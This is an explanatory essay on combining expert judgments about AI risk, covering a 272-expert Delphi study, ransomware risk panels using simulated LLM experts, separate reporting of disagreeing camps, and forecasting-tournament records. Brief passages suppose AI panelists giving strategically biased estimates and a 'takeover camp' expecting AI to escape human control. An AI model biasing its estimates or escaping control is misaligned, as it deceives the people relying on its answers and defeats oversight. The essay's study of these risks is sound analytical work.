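If experts moved mechanically toward the summary figure a facilitator showed them, showing the median could lower the mean by a third, and showing the mean could double the median. Real experts don't move so mechanically, but organisers can reduce this effect by showing all the estimates and the reasons for them instead of one summary figure.

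Convergence can also make a panel look more certain than it should. In the earlier example of five experts with typical errors of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the average had a typical error of 7.7. Suppose that discussion reduces each expert's typical error to 8 but raises the correlation to 0.9, because the experts now share most of their mistakes. The spread between them falls by nearly two thirds, but the average still has a typical error of 7.7. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* makes a related criticism of IDEA, that the formulas usually applied after the discussion assume the experts judged independently.

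The same illusion can arise when people leave between rounds. If the expert who estimated 50% gets tired of the questionnaires and drops out, the mean falls to 6.5% and the panel looks more united, although nobody has changed their mind.

Experts sometimes resist a figure they are shown. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which a cybersecurity specialist reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which had been secretly falsified along with their justifications. The specialist objected to all three. But this was one person in a field with some data, and the false figures came from a document rather than from respected colleagues. Publishing the first-round aggregate next to the final one is a better safeguard than relying on experts to object, because readers can see what the revision changed.

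### A Delphi study of 272 AI risk experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether Delphi is practical for AI risk. They held three rounds of online questionnaires in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed either two years of relevant work or three research contributions. Nearly all (98.9%) had the work experience, and 84% also had the research contributions. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, national policymakers, professors, and risk managers from large companies.

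The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" measures against the risks.

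In the second and third rounds, participants saw histograms of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, with an AI-written summary at the top. They could read every comment, but those short of time may have relied on the summary, giving a language model some influence over which arguments got attention.

The experts put the average chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changes. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity:

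| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

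The intervals show how much the mean might shift with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure disagreement among the experts, which Saeri and colleagues report was greatest about the chance of catastrophe. The mean can therefore be high even if most of the panel gave low estimates. For dangerous capabilities, which 120 people rated, 30 answers of 65% and 90 answers of 7% would give the reported mean of 21.5%. So the finding that experts see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 risks doesn't imply that most experts do. Medians would have helped show whether they do.

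The 18 figures also don't show that disaster is nearly certain. Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks are probably correlated and that they didn't ask about the combined chance. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Some risks also overlap. For example, an AI that helps to make a biological weapon could count under either of the first two rows of the table.

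### How much did the rounds do?

Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a good rate for such a long questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, but their main results don't include how far ratings moved between rounds. Readers therefore can't tell from those results whether three rounds gave a different answer from a single survey.

The comments suggest that at least some participants argued with one another rather than conforming. One was surprised that so few others saw a danger of toxic content in arts and recreation, and another dismissed a popular explanation of AI bias as "a mere hand-waving argument". The questionnaire also had participants' earlier answers already filled in, which made it easier to leave them unchanged. That would have reduced conformity, but also the effect of good arguments.

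The team set a demanding test of consensus for a different part of the survey, about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% (according to the main text) or 50% (according to the supplement) had to match the median exactly. The team did not apply this test to the severity estimates, because these were whole distributions. The catastrophe figures are therefore averages of what people believed after three rounds, and the team does not claim that the panel agreed on them. Saeri and colleagues say that the method exposed these disagreements without resolving them, and suggest that opponents could try joint research instead.

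### Who was on the panel, and who paid

The survey allows a rough check on whether confining people to their own specialities raised the estimates, because everyone could also choose the three risks that worried them most, whatever their field. Weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power and dangerous capabilities ranked near the top of both this list and the specialists' severity ratings. But over-reliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's worries and only 20th in the specialists' ratings, so specialists aren't always the most alarmed about their own subject.

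Saeri and colleagues admit that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people rather than one million. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. On the study's scale, a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic", and a million deaths ranked equal to permanent worldwide dictatorship. The team described the pragmatic measures only briefly, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

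Of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer, only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. If those nine had given estimates ten percentage points below everyone else's, excluding them would have raised the mean by about 0.4 points. The team's decision not to exclude anyone for having a stake therefore probably made little difference, at least where the stake was a job.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the listed authors work there. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or interpreted the data, and that the core team had no competing interests. Many participants are also named as authors, so readers can look up much of the panel, but not who gave which estimate. Cooke's analysts use a similar arrangement.

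### IDEA with nine cybersecurity experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, reports a much smaller panel that went into far more detail. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They studied ransomware attacks on smaller companies by organised criminals. The experts estimated ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, supposing that criminals had an AI that could solve a particular test task but nothing harder. There were five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each expert had about 50 estimates to make, each with the four parts that IDEA requires.

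The experts wrote down their estimates and reasons, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated again. To combine the results, a computer picked one expert at random, calculated the crime's total damage from that expert's estimates, and repeated this many times. Every expert had the same chance of being picked, so the method gave equal weight to each of the nine experts' full sets of estimates. This avoids combining one expert's number of attackers with another's damage per attack when the two might not make sense together.

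The researchers checked whether dissenters also gave wider ranges and found correlations between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A correlation of 1 would mean that the biggest dissenters were always the least certain. The researchers did not turn such scores into weights, which would have directly rewarded conformity.

The experts disagreed more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage as the AI's assumed abilities grew. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same at every level, perhaps only because a probability can't go above 100%. In their combined estimate of total damage, the mean was higher than the middle half of the results. A few very high estimates accounted for much of the average, as the 50% expert's did on the panel of five.

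*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier workshop from the same research programme, which split its experts into two groups and put colleagues from the same organisation in different ones. Each group had five minutes to discuss a task and two and a half minutes to revise, which is very little time to change someone's mind with an argument. Still, running two groups on the same evidence is a useful test for conformity. If each group agrees internally but the two end up far apart, the agreement depends partly on who was in the group. Jackson and colleagues note that groups of experts diverge on these cybersecurity questions, so even the human estimates are an uncertain standard for judging anything else.

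### Should simulated experts count?

The human study took weeks or months of part-time work for one kind of attack, and the researchers wanted to cover nine. They therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make estimates in the role of five invented cybersecurity specialists. One was a "red team operator", who attacks companies' systems to test their defences. In eight of the nine risk models, the estimates of how much AI helps attackers came only from these simulated experts, though a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

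For the ransomware model, the researchers could compare the two panels:

| | Nine human experts | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | — | Within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers, attacks and damage | — | Up to 70% lower than the human estimates |
| Spread between experts | Wider | Narrower |
| Uncertainty about total damage | Grew as the assumed AI became more capable | Showed no clear pattern |
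| A more capable AI means more total damage | Always | Not always |

The last row shows an actual error. An AI that can do a harder task can by definition do the easier ones, so the estimated damage should never fall as the tasks get harder.

In early experiments, a second Delphi round did not noticeably improve the simulated experts' estimates, so the researchers used only one round. Human experts can learn from each other because they know different things. The five simulated experts were roles played by one model and drew on the same training, which probably explains why discussion didn't help and why their estimates were so close together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging all five estimates reduces the typical error by only about 4% compared with using one.

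Counting each simulated expert as a person would give the single model behind them far too much influence. Suppose nine human experts expect an average of 100 attacks and five simulated ones expect 30. The combined estimate is 75 if all 14 count equally, and 93 if the five simulated experts share one vote.

The case for giving language models' estimates some weight is stronger than this comparison suggests. *Scalable Delphi* cites research in which models were nearly as accurate as human crowds on forecasting questions with known answers, and models have improved since. But it also cites a study in which simulated panels rated scenarios more favourably than people did and agreed with them only moderately. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) asked individual models for estimates, with no panel discussion. Jackson and colleagues report that the answers were informative but differed between models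 and were biased towards well-documented situations. That bias matters because the risks that governments most need estimates for are the least documented.

Using AI systems as panelists also creates a conflict of interest. Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed, and more capable ones might give strategically biased answers. The company that trained the model has a stake in how dangerous people think AI is, so a panel that excluded the company's staff but counted its model's estimates would be applying its rules inconsistently. Using models from several developers would reduce this problem but not remove it, since they learn from much of the same text.

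For now, a body would do better to publish simulated estimates next to the human aggregate than to include them in it. Where the two differ widely, as they did on the number of attackers, the human experts would know which assumptions to discuss again.

Simulated experts could eventually be given a vote because a language model can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, whereas Cooke's method is limited by having only ten or so per person. The questions would have to come from the relevant field and concern events after the model's training ended, so that it couldn't recall the answers. With that many answers, an analyst could measure the model's calibration far more precisely than any human expert's, and could estimate how strongly the five roles' errors are correlated before deciding how many votes they should share.

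## Reporting the disagreement instead of combining it

Experts may still disagree after discussion, as the specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did after three rounds. A body in this position can publish an average anyway, or it can keep the estimates separate and tell the government who believes what and why. People who prefer separate estimates think an average misleads when experts have different views of how the world works.

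### The case against a combined figure

The climate researcher David Keith argued in a 1996 essay, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*, that combining them is seldom appropriate in policy analysis. Averaging treats the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is right. If seven out of ten scientists trained on the same family of models, their theory gets seven-tenths of the weight, even though it may have no more evidence behind it than its rival. Keith preferred to work out what each expert's judgment implied for the decision.

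Granger Morgan, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who often worked with Keith, agrees in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on a 2014 article in *PNAS*. Morgan warns that when experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined distribution may represent nobody's judgment. Combining the views of the two experts on AI-enabled break-ins caused this problem, since the pooled median fell where neither expected the answer to be. Morgan objects most strongly to putting a combined distribution into a non-linear model, one whose output doesn't change in proportion to its inputs.

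Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, made a broader case in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*. He wants scientific advice to be "plural", setting out several reasonable interpretations, and "conditional", stating the assumptions and values each interpretation depends on. His main evidence is 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of them gave a tiny uncertainty range or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. This is good evidence against trusting a single confident study, though an average would at least have used all 63.

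### One row for each expert

In their climate studies, Morgan and colleagues interviewed scientists separately and drew each one's answer as its own bar or curve on a shared chart. In one of these studies, led by Kirsten Zickfeld and published in 2007, they asked 12 scientists whether warming could shut down the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries heat north. Assuming 4°C of warming by 2100, eight of them gave a collapse a probability clearly above zero, and three put it above 40%. Readers of the chart could see that a quarter of the panel was very worried and a third was hardly worried at all, which a mean would have hidden.

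The interviews also recorded the experts' reasons. Morgan had experts sort cards that named possible influences on the quantity, once by how strong each influence was and again by how much it added to their uncertainty. A junior colleague who had just reviewed the literature sat in and pointed out when an answer conflicted with some group's published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten that work, but more often they knew it and distrusted the group's instruments. An AI specialist might explain that laboratory tests of deceptive behaviour are too artificial to provide much evidence, and a government could then ask for better tests.

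Experts should give numbers as well as reasons, because words can hide a disagreement. Morgan asked members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee what probabilities they attached to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude among members. AI experts who all call catastrophe "unlikely" could disagree just as much.

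Experts also need a way to say that they don't know. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, their only option was "very low confidence", and they complained that this was different from a question being outside their expertise. The study also notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents report. Critics say the same about the UN panel's first report on AI.

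### Two camps and an average that neither believes

Suppose a government asks ten experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Five of them, the *tool camp*, think that AI will remain a tool under human control and that the danger comes from criminals who misuse it. They put the chance at 1%. The other five, the *takeover camp*, think AI systems may escape human control, and they put it at 39%. The mean is 20%, twenty times the tool camp's estimate and about half the takeover camp's.

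The camps also disagree about what would help. In this example, a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 points. The government could require safety audits and pay for better cyberdefence, which counts as a loss of 4 points. The tool camp thinks this would lower the risk from 1% to 0.5%, and the takeover camp thinks it would lower the risk from 39% to 30%. The government could instead limit the training of powerful models, which counts as a loss of 60 points. The tool camp thinks limits would not change the risk, and the takeover camp thinks they would cut it to 13%. The table gives the expected loss from each option, including the loss from the policy itself.

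| Option | Tool camp | Takeover camp | Mean of the two camps' losses | Loss from averaged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 390 | 200 | 200 |
| Audits and cyberdefence | 9 | 304 | 156.5 | 131 |
| Limits on training | 70 | 190 | 130 | 193 |

For the last column, an analyst averages the experts' inputs before calculating anything. The risk is then 20%, audits cut it by 37%, and limits cut it by 33%. Audits come out well ahead. If the analyst instead calculates each camp's losses and averages those, limits win. Limits do all their good in the world where the risk is high, and averaging the inputs breaks that link. In symbols, if $p$ is a camp's estimate of the risk and $r$ is the share of it that would remain under a policy, then in general

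$$\frac{p_1r_1 + p_2r_2}{2} \neq \frac{p_1+p_2}{2} \times \frac{r_1+r_2}{2}$$

This is why Morgan warns against putting combined judgments into a non-linear model. The study of AI-enabled ransomware avoided the error by calculating total damage from one expert's estimates at a time.

Even the mean of the two camps' losses depends on who was invited. If the takeover camp has probability $q$ of being right, limits have an expected loss of $70 + 120q$ and audits $9 + 295q$, so limits are better when $q$ is above about 35%. With the same evidence about AI, a chair who weights experts equally would choose limits on training after inviting five from each camp, but audits after inviting three from the takeover camp and seven from the tool camp.

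Defenders of averaging have a good reply for simpler decisions. Suppose a measure costing 60 points would halve the risk whichever camp is right. It would save 5 points if the tool camp is right and 195 if the takeover camp is right, an average of 100. Halving the average risk of 20% of 1,000 gives the same figure, so a government that accepts equal weights for the camps needs only the average to decide. The average loses something important only when the experts also disagree about what would work, as AI experts do.

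The spread of estimates can also mislead readers who look only at the typical case. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers a diagram showing that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. In the ten-expert case, though, nearly all the expected loss comes from the possibility that the takeover camp is right, so a government that planned only for a typical low-risk world would overlook most of its expected loss.

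### From separate positions to a decision

A body that reports the positions separately would ask each camp to write its own statement, with its estimate, its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind. The body would then say who holds each view. If the organisers followed Morgan, who picks experts to cover the range of responsible opinion and not to represent the field, the number of panel members in each camp doesn't show how common each view is. An even split of five members each may reflect only who was invited. A count should come from a survey, and the panel can describe its own members by field and employer.

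The body would next work out the decision under each position, as in the table. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, recommends this when experts' judgments differ a lot, and adds that such differences may be an advantage because they can reveal separate schools of thought. If every position leads to the same option, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision.

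Otherwise, the body can look for options that every camp prefers to doing nothing. Audits pass this test in the table, though the tool camp rates them only one point above doing nothing. Two real camps tried something similar in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. One camp, a group of forecasters, wrote *AI 2027* and expects superintelligence, probably within a decade. The other, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. They agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training, that whistleblowers need better protection, and that governments need their own technical staff. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid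 AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

So even camps that the public sees as opposites have some common ground. But their shared list leaves out limits on development, the most costly and contested option. In the ten-expert case, the takeover camp also thinks audits would still leave an expected loss of 304 points out of 390.

The last step is to publish minority statements. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes its members' differing recommendations on interest rates and their reasons, and Stirling asks why this isn't normal in science advice. Stirling served on the UK's 2003 science review of genetically modified crops, which reported gaps in knowledge and its members' differing views. Stirling says supporters and critics of the crops worked together better because neither side had to win.

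### Should extinction probabilities inform policy at all?

Publishing both camps' estimates still gives a minister the figures 1% and 39%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on such figures when the risk is human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the idea that a probability deserves only as much trust as the method behind it. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to generalise from. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.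 The participants debated for months, with money offered for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They also doubt that a good forecasting record on other subjects helps in estimating this risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the open release of AI models, it owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and an expert estimate of 10% doesn't give them one. They want governments to ignore surveys that report only researchers' combined estimates, and to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase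 the risk.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay when the newsletter was still called AI Snake Oil, answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and policies should also work well if the risk is high. This seems right. In the table, audits pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test and limits on training fail it, but choosing audits over limits loses 114 points if the takeover camp is correct. Calling a risk negligible is itself an estimate, and a test that checks only the low-risk case gives that estimate priority. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This principle is defensible, but it doesn't come from evidence about AI, and people who think a state has an equal duty to protect lives will reject it.

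Another reader of the essay pointed out that a bare probability of doom mixes the danger with a guess about how people will respond. If astronomers were sure they could deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be near zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting asteroids. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk from AI at 1% may be counting on strict regulation. The reader thought this made such estimates useless for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway and nobody can describe a world without such efforts. Saeri and colleagues partly avoided the problem by asking for estimates both with and without extra measures.

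Narayanan and Kapoor would also drop the numbers from public debate, because people read them so differently. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who regarded a 15% chance of doom as optimistic. But the EPA committee's trouble with "likely" suggests that words would be worse. If experts give reasons with their numbers, readers can see how far apart they are and why.

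The argument has since broadened. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, criticised Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* in a reply titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate, low-priority category and to not preparing for distant risks. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks past experience will be a poor guide after that.

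Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want to test claims about self-improvement directly to get early warning, and to make society's resilience central to managing the risks. These proposals are more useful to governments than an argument about whose estimate to believe, 1% or 39%. The two camps in Asterisk were also designing measurements that could show which side's forecast is coming true, and a body that reports disagreement could ask each side what it expects those measurements to show.

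### Who picks the views, and who picks from them

Reporting views separately doesn't remove the organisers' power, because they still choose which views to print. Morgan relied on personal judgment and a reading of the literature, and mentions that more formal methods exist. But organisers can no longer change the answer by adjusting how many seats each camp gets. Adding two members to the tool camp would lower the mean from 20% to about 17% but wouldn't change the statement of each position. Leaving out a whole position still distorts the report, and readers may never notice. Publishing the selection rule and accepting written statements from people outside the panel would make such an omission harder to hide.

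Critics also expect politicians to pick whichever view suits them, and the 63 energy studies show how easy that would be. Stirling replies that politicians can manipulate a single definitive answer more easily, and that a minister who has to choose between published views must take responsibility for the choice. The crop review partly supports him. Its minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, which made the pressure visible, although publishing the disagreements clearly hadn't prevented it. Stirling knows of no other UK science advisory committee whose minutes record such a thing. In a separate study of crops, civil servants told him that plural results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. These are one advocate's experiences, and they don't show that ministers make better decisions when given several views. Politicians can also be selective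 with a combined figure, by quoting the median or the mean, whichever suits them.

### False balance

A report that gives two positions a page each can create *false balance*, making them look equally well supported even when nearly all experts hold one of them. Morgan limits the range to "responsible" expert judgments and Stirling to "reasonable" interpretations, but somebody has to decide which views qualify. Separate reporting therefore needs an expertise screen, just as equal weighting does.

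A table with one row per expert protects against false balance better than a summary of positions. One dissenter among sixteen scientists takes up one row of sixteen, whereas a two-column summary gives that person's view half the space. The table still exaggerates a minority if the organisers invited extra dissenters to cover the range of views, so the report should print survey counts beside it.

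False balance is a smaller danger for AI than for subjects with a settled majority. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were split over whether "extremely bad" outcomes have at least a 5% chance, and neither side was a fringe. Even the middle half of the AI experts in the tournament gave estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The objection is stronger against giving equal space to the views that doom is nearly certain or that there is no risk, but a body could report how few experts hold those views instead of giving each a full statement.

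### When a regulator needs one number

A rule that takes effect when a risk passes 1% needs a single estimate of the risk. An official who receives estimates of 1% and 39% still has to combine them, perhaps with less knowledge than the experts. Regulators have averaged experts' judgments for similar reasons, and have had trouble defending it. Some reviewers objected when the EPA averaged experts' judgments about air pollution, according to an EPA memo (2004).

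Stirling, who has helped to set standards for toxic substances, thinks committees could spend less time negotiating a single interpretation, document their differences, and still reach a concrete decision, possibly faster. The Bank of England's committee, for example, publishes its members' disagreements and then sets one interest rate by majority vote, without treating the vote as proof that the majority is right.

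An AI regulator could copy this by publishing each camp's estimate along with the point at which the decision changes. In the ten-expert case, the regulator would tell the minister to choose limits on training if the takeover camp has more than about a 35% chance of being right, and audits otherwise. The minister still has to judge that chance, but deciding whether it is above about 35% is easier than estimating the exact probability of catastrophe, and voters can see what the minister decided.

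## Does a forecasting record show whose AI risk estimate to trust?

A minister judging how likely the takeover camp is to be right could start by checking which camp has forecast better so far. Cooke does something similar with seed questions, but a government could also use public forecasting records, which now cover several years of AI progress. If people who forecast well over a year or two also judge AI risk well, the government should listen mostly to them, and the arguments for equal weights or separate estimates become much weaker.

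A record can show three different skills, though. One person may be good at forecasting *capabilities*, such as an AI's score on a maths test next year; another at forecasting *harm*, such as how much money criminals will steal with AI's help; and a third at judging *events that happen once or never*, such as human extinction. An engineer who knows how fast models improve may know very little about how banks and police will respond to them.

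### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The idea that a forecasting record counts for more than credentials owes a lot to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how Tetlock collected political and economic predictions from specialists, waited to see which came true, and found that the specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who did much better, but their records come from questions that resolved within about two years.

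In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, tried to find out whether people who are better at short-range forecasting tend to hold particular views about long-range risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, some resolving within three years and others not until 2100.

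In the tournament's four stages, participants forecast alone, then worked in a team of only experts or only superforecasters, then worked in a mixed team, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to pay participants, so the organisers also tested payments for predicting what other participants would say, a skill they call *intersubjective accuracy*.

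The institute published the results in 2023. These are the medians for events by 2100, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |

Specialists and superforecasters differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war. The specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

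Four months of argument hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because they would never be shown wrong on a question about 2100. The researchers support this with their finding that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried the others were. The same bias could affect superforecasters, who didn't change their forecasts either and won't be scored on questions about 2100.

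In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants gave more ordinary explanations for why views hadn't converged. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Others thought written comment threads were a poor way to argue about something so complicated, or described a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. These complaints are believable, but a better format might not have helped much, since the institute later had opponents work together more closely and they still didn't converge.

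People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This looks more like a general readiness to expect disaster than specific knowledge about AI, and a forecasting record on AI questions would not measure that readiness. Selection may have played a part. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many in that movement regard AI as a leading threat. One commenter also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

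The estimates may depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on people who had already thought about the subject, but the size of the effect on experts was still unknown.

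### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to luck. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

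The even result hides large differences between subjects. This is the probability each group had given to what AI went on to do:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
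| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. Both expected faster progress in green technology than occurred, and there the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

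The specialists expected faster technical change than the generalists in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. If specialists generally expect their own field to move quickly, the AI experts' better record partly reflects which field they were in.

A government that wanted to set weights from these results would have to decide which ones count. One simple performance rule weights each group by the probability it gave to what happened. The table treats each group as a single forecaster and applies three versions of that idea to the medians for extinction by AI:

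| Basis for the weights | Weight on the AI experts | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 questions, on which the groups were about equal | 50% | 1.7% |
| Average probability on the four AI results | 72% | 2.3% |
| Probabilities on the four AI results multiplied together | 98.5% | 3.0% |

Multiplying is right only if the four results are independent tests, but all four reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. The middle row is therefore closer to what the record supports. A government that trusted only the superforecasters, because of their records before the tournament, would get an estimate of 0.38%.

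The scoring also gives some support to simple averages. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individuals were less accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median was no more accurate than the trend formula. A rule that weighted forecasts strictly by performance would have given much of the weight to the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

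### Do accurate forecasters worry less?

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-range estimates are most credible.

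This counts against anyone who says that superforecasters' low estimates deserve more trust because superforecasters are accurate. In this tournament they were no more accurate than the experts, and the more accurate people among the participants didn't hold lower estimates. It doesn't show that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If $R$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill, and $r$ is the true correlation between skill and worry, the correlation that researchers will see is about

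$$r_{\text{seen}} = r\sqrt{R}$$

If the true correlation were 0.3 and $R$ were 0.25, the institute would see a correlation of 0.15. With 169 people, that is at the edge of statistical significance, so the institute could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction.

More short-range questions might not show whose estimate to trust. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100.

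Some strong forecasters are also more worried than the average superforecaster. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave two examples, the group Samotsvety and the forecasting platform Metaculus, which had both done well in public contests two years running. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that they were more likely to notice the pattern because they shared these forecasters' view.

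### Eighteen months of underestimates

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so its participants had a fairly good excuse for underestimating language models. Forecasts from 2025 have less of one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions by several groups with what happened over the following 18 months:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
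|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
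| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
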